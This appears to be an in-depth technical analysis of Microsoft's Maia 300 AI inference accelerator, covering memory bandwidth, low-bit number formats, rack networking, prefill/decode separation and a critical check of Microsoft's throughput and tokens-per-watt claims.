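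In the BF16 test, a multiplication exceeded half of peak bandwidth only if its inputs and outputs together exceeded 119 megabytes. The matrix in the placement example is about that size, but many matrices in smaller models are smaller. If the lost time were a fixed delay for starting and finishing each multiplication, a 119-megabyte matrix would take 17 microseconds to transfer and another 17 for the delay, or 34 in total. With the same delay, Maia 300 would take 24 microseconds, so 2.57 times the bandwidth would make it only 1.4 times as fast.

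This is probably too pessimistic. Each multiplication in the test read its inputs from HBM and wrote its result back, whereas software for a whole model can start reading the next matrix before it has finished with the current one. The tests don't show how well this works, because they included no multiplication with fewer than 85 operations per byte, and decode in the worked example had 6 to 35. Microsoft's test of a complete model did cover that range, but the reported speed is too high for a single chip, so that test doesn't show it either.

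Timings varied very little between repetitions, which Microsoft attributes to the explicit programming and the absence of caches. Predictable timing helps when many units have to finish together.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Software can also get more from the same bandwidth by making the data smaller. An accelerator can store weights in a format that its multipliers can't use directly, as long as it converts them before multiplying.

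Maia 200 converts narrow-format data in the tiles' copy engines, as fast as they move it. The data can therefore stay compact in HBM, on the chip's internal network and in the cluster's SRAM. Peddie doesn't report where Maia 300 converts data, but if it also does so at this last stage, narrow formats will reduce traffic between its chiplets too.

The next table compares different formats for the 70 billion weights of the running example. MXFP8 is the 8-bit counterpart of MXFP4. Peddie doesn't give the exact size of Maia 300's sub-3-bit formats, so the last two rows show the 3-bit upper limit and a hypothetical 2-bit format with a shared scale.

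| Storage format | Bits per weight, with scale | Size of the weights | Time to read them at 18 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 140 GB | 7.8 ms |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 72 GB | 4.0 ms |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 37 GB | 2.1 ms |
| 3 bits | 3 | 26 GB | 1.5 ms |
| 2 bits with a shared scale | 2.25 | 20 GB | 1.1 ms |

Storing the weights at 3 bits each instead of in MXFP4 would save 11 gigabytes, and reading them would take only as long as reading the MXFP4 weights would if the bandwidth were 25.5 terabytes per second.

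The saving from smaller weights is largest for small batches and short texts. With 32 conversations of 32,768 tokens, the chip reads 172 gigabytes of cache in each step, so smaller weights would save only about 5 per cent. Storing the cache in MXFP4 instead of 8 bits would save much more, cutting the step from 11.6 milliseconds to 7.1. Narrow storage helps little in prefill, because conversion doesn't make the multipliers faster.

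Maia 200 also supports compressing weights as sparse data, which its copy engines can expand. Only 8 or 4 of every 16 numbers are stored, and the rest are zero. Microsoft doesn't describe the layout, but 16 extra bits per group would be enough to mark which numbers are stored. FP4 weights would then average 3 bits each with 8 of 16 stored, or 2 bits with 4 stored, before adding the scale. Maia 300's new formats could extend this idea, or they could use fewer bits for every number.

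### What narrow formats cost in accuracy

MXFP4 loses accuracy partly because its scale has to be a power of two. If the largest weight in a block is 0.06, the usual rule gives a scale of 1/128. The stored number should then be 7.68, but the largest number FP4 can store is 6, so the weight becomes 6/128, or 0.047, which is 22 per cent too small. A scale of 1/64 would store it as 4/64, or 0.0625, an error of only 4 per cent, but would round more of the block's small weights to zero.

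Nvidia's NVFP4 format reduces this problem by using finer scales and blocks of 16 numbers, but it takes 4.5 bits per number. Peddie doesn't explain what Microsoft enhanced in MXFP4, but the scale would be an obvious thing to improve first.

Dighe and Levin write that industry results consistently show robust accuracy with formats such as FP4. They name no study, and Microsoft has an interest in the claim because Maia's peak compute depends on FP4. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, provide some practical support. But OpenAI prepared these models for the format during training, which lets the weights adjust to the rounding. A developer who converts a model after training may lose more accuracy.

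The case for using less than 3 bits per weight is weaker. Three bits allow eight values per weight, while two bits allow only four. The launch coverage includes no accuracy results for Maia 300's formats. Microsoft could use these smaller formats only for the weights that tolerate rounding best, such as those of some experts, and keep the rest in MXFP4. It could also train its own MAI models to work with the smaller formats. Until Microsoft publishes accuracy results, it would be unwise to rely on the times in the last two rows of the table.

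NAND Research warns that Maia 200 may be too slow for teams that need the higher precision of BF16 to maintain quality. According to Microsoft's paper, the chip's peak BF16 speed is that of its tensor units. NAND Research had supposed it was that of the vector units.

### The vector processor and softmax

The vector processors, which handle the calculations between matrix multiplications, may limit prefill more than the earlier estimates suggest. For each query head and pair of tokens, attention needs 512 operations from the tensor unit if the head works with lists of 128 numbers. For softmax, the vector processors have to find the largest sum, subtract it from the others, compute the exponentials and add them up. Each exponential can take several multiplications and additions. The vector processors may also have to convert the results to a narrow format for the next matrix multiplication.

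In Maia 200, a tile's tensor unit performs 131 trillion operations per second in FP8, while its vector processor performs about 3 trillion with 16-bit numbers. To keep up with the tensor unit, the vector processor can perform only 12 operations on each pair. If the tensor unit ran in FP4, the limit would be six.

ServeTheHome reports a peak of 1.65 petaFLOPS in Microsoft's attention tests, a third of the chip's FP8 peak. If the vector processors limited the speed, they needed about 34 operations per pair. At 1.65 petaFLOPS, attention over the 32,768-token prompt would take 0.85 seconds on Maia 200 instead of the 0.14 seconds its FP4 peak implies, and the whole prefill would take about 1.3 seconds instead of 0.59.

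This makes Maia 300's new vector instructions for softmax and format conversion important. If they halved the number of vector operations and nothing else about the vector processors changed, attention would take 0.43 seconds. With 36 per cent more tensor compute for the weights as well, prefill would take about 0.76 seconds, 1.7 times as fast as on Maia 200. The extra tensor compute alone would make prefill only 1.1 times as fast.

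The vector work is less of a problem in decode. For 32 conversations of 32,768 tokens, it would take Maia 200's vector processors less than 2 of the 30 milliseconds in each step, and it can overlap with reads from HBM.

### Signs of poor placement and the work of porting

During decode, idle multipliers do not reliably indicate a problem. In the batch of 32 long conversations, Maia 300's multipliers would be idle about 90 per cent of the time even with perfect placement. Microsoft can therefore lower the clock speed of Maia 200's compute circuits on chips that only do decode, while keeping the memory at full speed.

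Idle memory is more informative, and an engineer can narrow down the cause by looking at what else is busy:

- If the links between the chiplets are full while the stacks run below their peak, the data is probably beside the wrong chiplets.
- If one chiplet's stacks are at full speed and the others have stopped, the load is uneven.
- If the memory, the links and the multipliers are all idle, the software has probably issued its copies too late, or the chip is waiting for other accelerators.

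Microsoft provides a profiler for finding such problems on Maia 200, along with a debugger and a simulator that lets teams prepare a model before they have the chip. Programmers start from PyTorch, a framework for AI models. Dighe and Levin describe three ways to produce kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation. Programmers can take them from Microsoft's library, write them in Triton and leave most of the planning to a compiler, or write them in Microsoft's language, NPL, to control each copy and each location in SRAM.

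Programmers still have to trade convenience for speed. ServeTheHome notes that kernels need tuning to perform best on Maia 200, and NAND Research expects that customers will need considerable engineering work to adapt memory layouts and perhaps the way they serve models. On Maia 300, programmers also have to decide which stack to put each piece of data in. A kernel that treats all of HBM alike might still run, but it could send most of its reads to distant stacks.

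New kinds of models add to the work because they can need new kernels. A kernel for ordinary attention can't be reused unchanged for DeepSeek's compressed version, and Kimi-K3's layers that summarise the text need yet another. Until someone writes good kernels for a new model, it may run slowly on Maia or stay on GPUs. Microsoft can justify months of tuning for the few models behind Copilot, because a small improvement saves money on an enormous number of requests. Tuning the less popular models on Foundry might never save enough to justify the effort.

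## How work is spread over a rack and a superpod

Some models are too large for one Maia 300. According to Microsoft's August paper, most current demand is for models with around a trillion weights. In MXFP4, a trillion weights take up 531 gigabytes, and one accelerator holds 288. Two accelerators could store them but would have only 45 gigabytes left for KV caches, which is enough for eight conversations of 32,768 tokens if each token takes as much cache as in the 70-billion-weight example.

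A model that fits on one accelerator may still run faster on several, because each reads only part of the weights and they read in parallel. But the accelerators have to exchange intermediate results, which can cancel much of the gain.

### From tray to superpod

In Peddie's description of the system, four accelerators share a tray with a host processor, storage and cooling. A rack holds 24 of these trays and three switch trays with two switch chips each. Direct links connect the accelerators of a tray in pairs, and the rest of the rack's traffic goes through the switches over electrical connections. Optical links and a second tier of switches join up to 128 racks into a superpod.

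| | Accelerators | HBM capacity | Total memory bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 4 | 1.15 TB | 72 TB/s | – |
| Rack | 96 | 27.6 TB | 1,728 TB/s | 167 kW |
| Superpod | 12,288 | 3,539 TB | 221,184 TB/s | 21 MW |

Maia 200 relies more on direct links. Each chip has 28 network links of 50 gigabytes per second, of which 20 go to the other three chips on the tray and eight go to switches. StorageReview's *Maia 200 signals Microsoft's push toward custom silicon for AI inference* explains that this keeps the most intensive local traffic off the switched network. Maia 300 has direct links only between pairs, so it must send more of its traffic through switches, but there is less reason for software to keep a group of cooperating accelerators on one tray.

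If each of the 96 accelerators draws the 950 watts that HardverFokusz lists, together they account for about 91 of the rack's 167 kilowatts. The other 76 kilowatts supply everything else and probably include some reserve. *微软推出 Maia 300 自研 AI 芯片，明年拟部署超百万颗以降低算力成本* (杨, 2026) gives 142 kilowatts for Nvidia's GB300 rack with 72 GPUs. That is about 2.0 kilowatts of rack power per GPU, compared with 1.7 per Maia 300, though the GB300 belongs to the generation before Rubin.

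Liquid carries away more than 80 per cent of a Maia 300 rack's heat, and air cools the memory and storage. Operators can connect the rack to the building's water supply or, in an air-cooled data centre, add a heat exchanger.

### One network instead of two

Large AI systems usually have two networks. A scale-up network links the accelerators in a rack closely enough for them to work on the same layer of a model. A slower scale-out network connects the racks. Nvidia uses its own NVLink for scale-up and Ethernet or InfiniBand for scale-out. Deutscher notes that moving data from one network to the other usually involves the host processor or a separate network card.

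Maia 300 uses one Ethernet-based network for traffic inside the rack and traffic to other racks, so it needs no separate network card. The network can also shift bandwidth between the two, depending on the workload.

The technical details are public only for Maia 200, whose network controllers are part of the chip. The receiving chip first sends the address where the data should go. The sender's controller then splits the message into packets, spreads them over several paths and writes them directly into the receiving chip's SRAM or HBM. When all the data has arrived, the controllers increment semaphores, as the copy engines do inside the chip. Software can therefore plan a transfer to another accelerator much as it plans a copy between local memories.

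Microsoft tested this with eight Maia 200s on two trays, with each chip collecting data from all the others. Large transfers reached 94 per cent of the maximum bandwidth, and small ones reached 78 per cent of the limit set by the network's delay. These are good results, but a test of eight chips can't show how the network behaves when thousands send data at once.

Microsoft says each Maia 300 accelerator has up to 750 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for traffic between racks. It's unclear whether this is the speed in each direction or the sum of both. Microsoft has used both conventions for Maia 200. Its launch post gives 2.8 terabytes per second in total, and the August paper gives 1.4 terabytes per second in each direction.

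The size of the switches suggests that 750 gigabytes per second is the sum of both directions. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, one of the largest Ethernet switch chips, handles 102.4 terabits per second, so six of them provide 800 gigabytes per second for each of the 96 accelerators. Data that leaves the rack uses this capacity twice, on the link from the accelerator and on the link to the second tier, so at most 400 gigabytes per second per accelerator could leave. Unless Microsoft has much larger switch chips, the likely speed is 375 gigabytes per second each way, and the following estimates use that figure.

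Even this is a large improvement on Maia 200, whose first-tier switches each serve 48 chips and have only a third as much bandwidth to the second tier as to the chips. If all 48 send data out at once, each gets about 133 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Rubin has 1,800 gigabytes per second each way inside the rack but only about 200 outside it. Microsoft's design therefore suits work that crosses racks better than work that needs the fastest links within one.

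### Dividing a model between accelerators

There are three main ways to divide a model:

- In tensor parallelism, each accelerator stores a slice of every large matrix and computes part of every layer. The accelerators then have to add up their partial results, usually twice per layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator or group stores several complete layers and passes its output to the next one.
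- In expert parallelism, each accelerator stores some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts. Every token's activations travel to the chosen experts, and the results travel back.

Of these, only tensor parallelism makes all the accelerators read weights for the same token at the same time. The model with 70 billion 4-bit weights has 80 layers, so each token requires 160 exchanges, two per layer. The next calculation usually can't start until the exchange is complete. Microsoft estimates that a small message takes about 4 microseconds to pass through Maia 200's switches. If Maia 300 has the same delay, 160 exchanges take 0.64 milliseconds. The table shows the effect for a single user with almost no text in the cache.

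| Accelerators | Time to read the weights | Time for exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 ms | – | 510 |
| 2 | 0.97 ms | 0.64 ms | 620 |
| 4 | 0.49 ms | 0.64 ms | 890 |
| 8 | 0.24 ms | 0.64 ms | 1,130 |

Eight accelerators have eight times the memory bandwidth of one but generate text only 2.2 times as fast. Adding more accelerators could never raise the speed to 1,600 tokens per second, because the exchanges between them would alone take 0.64 milliseconds per token. Faster HBM would barely help once the exchanges take up most of the time. The second row is somewhat pessimistic, since two accelerators with a direct link don't have to go through a switch.

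Larger batches also have to move more data. With 32 conversations of 32,768 tokens each, eight accelerators would spend 1.4 milliseconds of each step reading memory and about 1.7 milliseconds exchanging results. The step would be 3.7 times as fast as on one accelerator.

The eight accelerators would produce more total output if each had its own copy of the model and served 32 users. Each step would then take 11.5 milliseconds. If all eight shared one copy and served the same 256 users, each step would take about 14.2 milliseconds, including 4.4 for exchanges. Software may be able to hide part of the exchange time by fetching the next weights during an exchange. Tensor parallelism is therefore mainly useful for models that are too large for one accelerator and for services that need very quick replies.

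In prefill, the amount of data is a bigger problem than the delay. The activations for 32,768 tokens take up 537 megabytes at 16 bits per number. To add up partial results across eight accelerators, each must send about 940 megabytes per exchange, which takes 2.5 milliseconds at 375 gigabytes per second. All 160 exchanges would take 0.4 seconds, while the arithmetic, split across the eight accelerators, would take 0.05 seconds. Eight accelerators would therefore process the prompt hardly any faster than one.

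Peddie reports that Microsoft keeps tensor parallelism inside a rack. This makes sense because traffic within the rack avoids the second tier of switches and can use the direct links between pairs.

Pipeline parallelism needs far less communication. For the same prompt, a group of accelerators passes on 537 megabytes once, which takes 1.4 milliseconds even between racks. But it doesn't speed up decode for a single user, because a token must still go through the layers one after another. The groups' memory bandwidth adds up only when each group works on a different batch.

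Expert parallelism falls in between. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers. With 8-bit numbers on the way out and 16-bit numbers on the way back, this moves about 170 kilobytes per token per layer. For an accelerator with 32 users, these transfers would take roughly 1.3 milliseconds per step, including message delays, and longer between racks. That is acceptable when the target is 20 milliseconds per token.

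The model in the earlier example, with 128 experts per layer, needs a batch of about 3,100 tokens to balance Maia 300's arithmetic with its bandwidth. One accelerator with 32 users can't supply that many, but a rack of 96 such accelerators supplies 3,072. As with chiplets, though, an uneven load makes the other accelerators wait for the busiest one.

Dividing a model also makes failures more serious, because one broken accelerator can stop its whole group. Peddie reports that schedulers can use spare capacity in another rack of the superpod without changing the kernels.

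### Separate accelerators for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share an accelerator. Maia 300 takes at least 0.43 seconds to process a prompt of 32,768 tokens, and other users whose answers the accelerator is generating may have to wait that long for their next token. Microsoft therefore runs prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators, called workers, and sizes each group independently.

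A request with a 32,768-token prompt and a 500-token answer would go through the system as follows:

1. A scheduler sends the prompt to a prefill worker.
2. The worker processes the prompt layer by layer, which produces the first token of the answer and 5.4 gigabytes of keys and values.
3. The network copies this KV cache to the HBM of a decode worker. InfoQ points out that the data stays on the same network throughout.
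4. The decode worker adds the request to its batch and produces the other 499 tokens. With 47 such conversations on one accelerator, each step takes 16 milliseconds, so the answer takes about 8 seconds.

Copying the cache takes about 7 milliseconds if 750 gigabytes per second is the speed in one direction, or 14 if it is the sum of both. The user would hardly notice either delay, and most of the copying can overlap with prefill because each layer's 67-megabyte share of the cache is ready as soon as that layer is finished. Sending that share takes 0.2 milliseconds, while computing the next layer takes about 5.

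The copies don't put much load on the network either. A decode accelerator with 47 conversations finishes one every 0.17 seconds, so it has to receive 5.4 gigabytes in that time, or 32 gigabytes per second. This is 8 per cent of the likely bandwidth, though it would be about 42 per cent if answers were only 100 tokens long.

This kind of request doesn't need such a fast network. An ordinary 400-gigabit network card would send the cache in 0.11 seconds, and most of that time could still overlap with prefill. The speed matters more for agents. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 2,000 tokens to a history of 30,000, the prefill worker may have to fetch the history's 4.9-gigabyte cache from elsewhere. Prefill takes only about 32 milliseconds, so fetching the cache in 13 milliseconds is much better than taking 98 with the ordinary card.

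### Long documents and chat

Peddie writes that a service for long documents would give more hardware to prefill, while a chat service would give more to decode. The next table gives estimates of the difference for a rack of Maia 300s that runs the 70-billion-weight model with a copy on each accelerator. The chat server has kept the KV cache of the conversation, so it only has to process the latest message. The target for both services is 20 milliseconds per token.

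| | Long documents | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens to process | 32,768 | 200 |
| Length of the conversation | 32,768 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Tokens in the answer | 500 | 500 |
| Accelerator time for prefill | 430 ms | 2 ms |
| Accelerator time for decode | 170 ms | 14 ms |
| Accelerators for prefill | 69 | 12 |
| Accelerators for decode | 27 | 84 |

A fixed division would waste much of the hardware. If an operator used the long-document division for chat, 27 accelerators would have to do work that needs 84, and the service could handle only about a third as many requests. The best division also changes during the day as people use different services, so an operator has to keep adjusting it. Because every Maia 300 can do both jobs, adjusting the division only requires loading different software and perhaps different weights.

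### Evidence for separating the phases

The idea dates from late 2023. In *Splitwise* (2023), researchers from the University of Washington and Microsoft used records of real requests to simulate clusters of Nvidia GPUs. Their designs achieved up to 1.4 times the throughput at 20 per cent lower cost, or 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power. *DistServe* (2024) reported serving up to 7.4 times as many requests within the same time limits. Its main baseline was an early version of vLLM, which let long prompts interrupt decode, so the gain over current software is probably smaller.

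Results from large services followed in 2025. *Mooncake* (2025) describes the system behind Moonshot's Kimi, which handled 115 per cent more requests than its predecessor on one type of Nvidia GPU and 107 per cent more on another. Part of this improvement came from storing and reusing KV caches across many machines. DeepSeek reported using groups of 32 GPUs for prefill and 144 for decode. On average, each eight-GPU server processed 73,700 prompt tokens per second in a prefill group, including cached tokens, or produced 14,800 tokens per second in a decode group.

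Separating prefill from decode doesn't always help. Nvidia's *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), which compared hundreds of thousands of configurations, found it most effective for large models and for requests with long prompts. According to *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025), separation works best when users need a steady stream of tokens but can wait for the first one. Running both phases on the same GPUs works better when the first token is urgent and later ones are not.

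The main alternative is to cut a prompt into pieces and process one piece during each decode step. In theory, this makes better use of the chip, because prefill uses the multipliers that decode leaves idle. In the 16 milliseconds a Maia 300 takes to read the caches of 47 conversations, its multipliers could process about 1,100 prompt tokens. With perfect overlap, the long-document request would take 0.43 seconds of accelerator time instead of 0.60.

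Actual chips won't overlap the phases that well. The pieces compete with decode for SRAM and memory bandwidth, and any piece that takes too long delays every user in the batch. By the earlier estimate, Maia 300 also may not have enough power to run its memory and multipliers at full speed together. Separating the phases avoids this problem because each phase mostly needs either the memory or the multipliers.

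Microsoft says in its paper that operators can separate the phases on Maia 200, but gives no measurements of the benefit. Evidence from GPUs suggests that Maia 300 should gain too, especially with long prompts, but doesn't show by how much.

### One chip for both phases, or two

When prefill and decode run on separate accelerators, those accelerators can be of different types. Nvidia announced a GPU for prefill, Rubin CPX, in September 2025. It has 30 petaFLOPS of FP4 compute but uses GDDR7, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* describes how Amazon and Cerebras combine their chips, with Amazon's Trainium 3 computing the KV cache and Cerebras's SRAM-based processors handling decode.

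On the earlier power budget, a 950-watt chip with only Maia 200's bandwidth might reach 21 petaFLOPS, enough to process the long prompt in 0.28 seconds. If Microsoft used this chip for prefill and Maia 300 for decode, the long-document service could handle a third more requests with the same number of accelerators. The chat service would gain only about 4 per cent, because it does little prefill.

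A second chip would cost a great deal to design, but at Microsoft's scale the savings may justify it. Needing 100,000 fewer accelerators out of a million would save about 500 million dollars at the package cost estimated earlier. The loss of flexibility is a stronger objection. If demand moved from long documents to chat, Microsoft would have too many prefill chips. They could still do decode, but at about half the speed of Maia 300. Engineers would also have to write and tune kernels for two designs.

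Microsoft can get some of the benefit of a second chip by adjusting clock speeds, as it does on Maia 200. That saves power in decode but doesn't add multipliers for prefill. If Microsoft used GPUs for prefill, both kinds of chip would need a compatible KV cache format, and the data would have to cross from one network to another. Microsoft designed Maia 300's single network to avoid such crossings.

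## How to test Microsoft's performance claims

Estimates based on specifications give upper limits for a chip. Microsoft's own figures are for whole systems, so they should also reflect the network and the software. Microsoft makes three claims:

- A full Maia 300 rack produces up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack.
- It delivers more than 2.5 times the performance per watt.
- Maia 300 produces 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems".

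| Claim | Baseline | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 times the tokens | A Maia 200 rack, with half as many accelerators | Which workload gives the maximum, and how much a typical one gains |
| More than 2.5 times the performance per watt | Maia 200 | Whether "performance" means tokens, and whether the watts are those of the chip or the rack |
| 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt | Unnamed GPU systems | Which GPU, with which software, and whether the megawatt includes cooling |

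Launch coverage doesn't give the model, the context length, the number format or the speed each user gets for any of the three figures. The figures are probably projections, at least in part, because production racks are not due until 2027. Deutscher writes that Microsoft "estimates" the 40 per cent and "expects" the sevenfold gain. Microsoft does have prototype chips (Borkar and Dighe show one in their post), so it may have measured some of the inputs.

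### Seven times the tokens per rack

A Maia 300 rack holds twice as many accelerators as a Maia 200 rack, so Peddie puts the gain per chip at about 3.5 times. He also calculates that the new rack has five times the memory bandwidth, which he thinks explains much of the gain. Microsoft's figure for the rack is an "up to" figure, and a rack that only did prefill would gain less, about 2.7 times, because it has twice as many chips, each with 1.36 times the peak compute.

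The running example, a dense model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, shows how far memory can explain Microsoft's decode claim. Maia 200 has room in memory for 33 conversations of 32,768 tokens, and Maia 300 has room for 47. With memory full, a decode step takes 30.3 milliseconds on Maia 200 and 16.0 on Maia 300. At best, Maia 200 produces about 1,090 tokens per second and Maia 300 about 2,940, which is 2.7 times as many per chip and 5.4 times as many per rack.

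To reach 3.5, Maia 300 needs another factor of 1.3. Microsoft hasn't explained where it comes from, so the following possibilities are inferences.

Narrower number formats could easily supply it. If Maia 300 stored the KV cache in MXFP4 while Maia 200 kept it in 8 bits, Maia 300 would have room for 88 conversations and could produce about 5,540 tokens per second. The gain per chip would be 5.1, well above Microsoft's figure. But Maia 200 can use 4-bit numbers too, and if both chips stored the cache in MXFP4, the gain would fall back to 2.7. Storing only the weights in fewer bits would help much less. With 3-bit weights on Maia 300 alone, the gain would be 2.8.

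The larger rack helps a little with very large models. Suppose each rack holds one copy of a model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 5 per cent of a Maia 200 rack's memory but 2 per cent of a Maia 300 rack's, which leaves more room for caches. If both racks fill their memory and read all of it at every step, the gain per rack is a factor of 5.3, compared with 5.1 from bandwidth alone. The network might add more, since a group of 96 Maia 200s would send some of its traffic between racks over slower links.

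Better software could also explain the difference. In Microsoft's tests, memory-bound multiplications on Maia 200 reached at most 56 per cent of peak bandwidth. If software for Maia 300 raised that to 73 per cent, it would account for the whole factor of 1.3. A gain of this size wouldn't be unusual. Nvidia reports that in April 2026 the cloud company Nebius got up to 2.7 times as many tokens from a GB300 rack as the same type of rack had produced six months earlier, in the DeepSeek-R1 server scenario of the industry benchmark MLPerf. Some of Maia 300's advantage could therefore come from software that would also speed up Maia 200.

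### Throughput at a stated speed per user

A total throughput figure means little without the speed at which each user receives tokens, because an operator can trade one for the other by changing the batch size.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives two points on this curve for one GPU configuration. At about 25 tokens per second for each user, each GPU produced about 5,900 tokens per second in total. At 260 tokens per second for each user, that total fell to about 200. Users got their answers about ten times as fast, but throughput per GPU fell by a factor of about 30. Comparing one chip at the first point with another at the second could therefore be very misleading.

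The same problem affects a comparison of two Maia generations. The next table uses the running example, with one copy of the model on each accelerator and different limits on the time per token.

| Longest time per token | Tokens per second, Maia 200 | Tokens per second, Maia 300 | Gain per accelerator | Gain per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,090 | 2,940 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 20 ms | 970 | 2,940 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
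| 10 ms | 625 | 2,700 | 4.3 | 8.6 |

With a limit of about 13.5 milliseconds per token, or 74 tokens per second for each user, the gain per rack is sevenfold. Memory bandwidth and capacity alone could then account for Microsoft's figure, without better software or narrower number formats. The gain is this large because Maia 200 needs 5 milliseconds to read the weights, so a tighter limit leaves it less time for the users' caches.

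A careful operator wouldn't run Maia 200 this way. If the four chips on a tray shared one copy of the model, each would read only a quarter of the weights. Even with 0.64 milliseconds per token for exchanges between chips, each chip could produce slightly more than 1,000 tokens per second within the 10-millisecond limit, and Maia 300's advantage would shrink from 4.3 times to about 2.6 times. A fair test therefore has to let each system use its best configuration, which may differ from one speed to the next.

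### Performance per watt

Readers can check the second claim against the first. If a Maia 300 rack draws 167 kilowatts, produces seven times the tokens and is 2.5 times as efficient, a Maia 200 rack must draw 167 × 2.5 / 7, or about 60 kilowatts. This is a minimum because the claims are "more than 2.5" and "up to seven", and a higher efficiency ratio or a lower token multiple would raise the result.

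That would be about 1.2 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the other equipment, which is plausible for a 750-watt chip. If the other equipment adds power in the same proportion in a Maia 200 rack as in a Maia 300 rack, the older rack would draw about 66 kilowatts and the improvement would be 2.8-fold. The two claims are therefore consistent, but this doesn't confirm either one. If the sevenfold gain is too high, the efficiency gain may be too high for the same reason.

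The check also assumes that both figures refer to the same workload. In the running example with full memory, the gain of 2.7 per chip would be only 2.1 per watt, since Maia 300 draws about a quarter more power. A gain of more than 2.5 per watt would again have to come partly from formats, software or the choice of response speed.

### Which GPU did Microsoft compare it with?

Deutscher thinks "leading GPU-based systems" probably refers to Nvidia's products, but it could mean any of at least two generations. The GB300 rack was already in use when Microsoft announced Maia 300, while Rubin will be the more relevant competitor in 2027.

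The table compares complete racks. It uses 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 15 petaFLOPS of dense FP4 compute for each GPU in a GB300 rack. The power range for a Rubin rack, roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, comes from press reports.

| Rack | Memory bandwidth per kilowatt | FP4 compute per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300, 72 GPUs | 4.1 TB/s | 7.6 petaFLOPS |
| Nvidia Rubin, 72 GPUs | 6.9 to 8.3 TB/s | 11 to 13 petaFLOPS |
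| Microsoft Maia 300, 96 accelerators | 10.3 TB/s | 7.9 petaFLOPS |

A 40 per cent advantage could come from a comparison with either Rubin or GB300. For memory-bound decode, Maia 300 should have an advantage of 24 to 50 per cent over Rubin. Against GB300, it would have about 2.6 times the bandwidth per kilowatt but only 4 per cent more compute, so a workload with a lot of prefill could also produce a 40 per cent advantage.

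A 40 per cent advantage over Rubin would make Maia 300 very competitive in 2027, at least for decode. The same advantage over GB300 might disappear once Rubin replaces it. A workload dominated by long prompts could even favour Rubin, which has 1.4 to 1.7 times as much FP4 compute per kilowatt as Maia 300.

The date of the GPU result also matters, because Nvidia's gain of up to 2.7 times in six months is much larger than the advantage Microsoft claims. A comparison with old GPU software could be out of date before the first Maia 300 enters production.

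### Objections to tokens per watt

Practitioners have questioned the efficiency claim, as InfoQ reported, and there are good reasons to be careful with the metric, whoever uses it.

Performance per watt matters to operators because a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, and the operator earns more from it if each megawatt produces more tokens. Nvidia, which sells its own systems on this metric, calls it "a metric that can't be gamed" in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. That description is too generous, because the result depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the chip.

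The most important factor is probably how much of each prompt the server can take from the KV cache. tianpan.co's *Token-Per-Watt* (2026), a practitioner's article from before the Maia 300 launch, says that well-organised workloads get 80 to 90 per cent of their prompt tokens from the cache, while badly organised ones get only 20 to 30 per cent. At 25 per cent, the chips have to process five times as many prompt tokens as at 85 per cent. The article calls this the largest single influence on energy use in most systems, but a company-wide total shows neither the cache rate nor the batch size.

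The effect is even larger if the count includes prompt tokens that the server took from the cache. SemiAnalysis has built a benchmark from real sessions of programming agents. The median input is 140,000 tokens, and in the median case the cache could in theory supply up to 99.2 per cent of the input. The chip would then process only about 1,100 new tokens, so a company that counted all 140,000 would report about 125 times as many prompt tokens as its chips had processed. Microsoft's "tokens" could mean output tokens or all tokens.

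Tokens also differ in value. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to answer a question that another model answers in 200. If both run at the same number of tokens per watt, the second answers far more questions with the same electricity. The metric is therefore a poor guide to the energy needed to finish a task, though this doesn't distort a comparison of two chips running the same model in the same way. tianpan.co recommends measuring the power used for each type of task instead, with separate figures for the model, the batch size and the cache.

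The result also depends on which measure of power is the denominator. According to SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt*, its benchmark divides throughput by the utility power that an operator has to reserve, including losses in power delivery and cooling. This models capacity rather than measuring energy use, so it is appropriate for deciding how many racks fit on a site. But a chip may draw much less than its rated power during decode, so comparing electricity bills could give a different result from comparing reserved megawatts. Microsoft's phrase "tokens per megawatt" suggests that it means capacity, although it could equally have used the racks' rated power without the building's overhead.

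### Maia 200's record

Microsoft made similar claims for Maia 200, so that chip's record might indicate how far to trust the new ones. In January, Microsoft said Maia 200 gave 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet, but didn't name the hardware or the workload.

Outsiders can't easily check a claim about cost, because it depends on prices that Microsoft doesn't publish. A slower chip can also offer better performance per dollar. For example, a chip with 65 per cent of a GPU's performance at half the price would offer 30 per cent more. Part of Microsoft's gain may come from a lower price, since it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its own chips.

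By October, Microsoft had a more specific claim, reported by Chiappetta, that Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs for AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks. These products already run on the chip, so the figure probably comes from measurements, which are better evidence than projections. But Microsoft chose the workloads and the GPUs, and it probably moved the features that suit Maia 200 to the chip first.

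Microsoft's efficiency claims for Maia 200 and Maia 300 don't fit a single baseline. If Maia 200 is 1.7 times as efficient as leading GPUs, and Maia 300 is at least 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, then Maia 300 should be at least 4.25 times as efficient as those GPUs, but Microsoft claims only 1.4 times. Unless the workloads differ, the GPUs in the newer comparison would have to be about three times as efficient as those in the older one.

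Microsoft may have compared Maia 200 with GPUs it already owned and Maia 300 with Rubin, which would make the 40 per cent figure more impressive than it looks. Or the office features may suit Maia unusually well, while the newer figure covers a broader range of work. Either way, multiplying the claims together would be a mistake.

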